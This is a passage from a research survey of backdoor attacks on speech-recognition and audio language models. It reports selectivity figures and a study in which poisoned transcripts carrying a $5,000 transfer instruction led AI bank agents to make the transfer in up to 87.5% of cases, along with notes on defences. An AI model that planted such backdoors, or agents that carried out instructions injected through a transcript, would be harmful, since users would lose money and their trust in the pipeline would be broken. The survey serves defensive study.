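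|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 9.9%, 26.3% |

The first two models only produce transcripts. The Qwen models are audio language models, which connect a speech encoder to a large language model and can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. They were much less selective, replacing 26% and 19% of the transcripts of non-target speakers on FLEURS, which a developer would notice quickly. Whisper's 90.2% is less certain than it looks, because it had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points over three training runs.

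A false transcript can do more harm than a false label when another program acts on it. In a further test, the tampered model altered 96.9% of the target's transcripts by adding an instruction to transfer $5,000. Krčo and colleagues passed these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The agents, which included GPT-4o and three Claude models, received only the text, so they could not check it against the recording. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription made the backdoor activate less often, but an attacker who prepared for this could get around it.

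When a model's output is open-ended, researchers must also decide what counts as a secure response. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) defines a secure model as one whose behaviour remains stable and predictable under malicious changes to its input. It treats refusing harmful spoken requests as a matter of safety, separate from security. An attack could therefore succeed even if every word of the transcript were correct, by making the model carry out a request it would normally refuse.

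Backdoor research is expanding towards these models. In 2024, Bartolini and colleagues knew of only one other backdoor attack on a large speech-to-text model of this type, in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Krčo and colleagues cite two more studies from 2026, one on backdoors in audio language models and one on how such triggers spread through a speech pipeline. They also write that earlier backdoors based on properties of the voice "focus on small classification models". But GDBACK, STEP and *DRL-CLBA*, also from 2026, still test classifiers. Attacks that leave the model unchanged have long targeted full transcription. Carlini and colleagues played hidden commands to phones in 2016, before Google had published Speech Commands.
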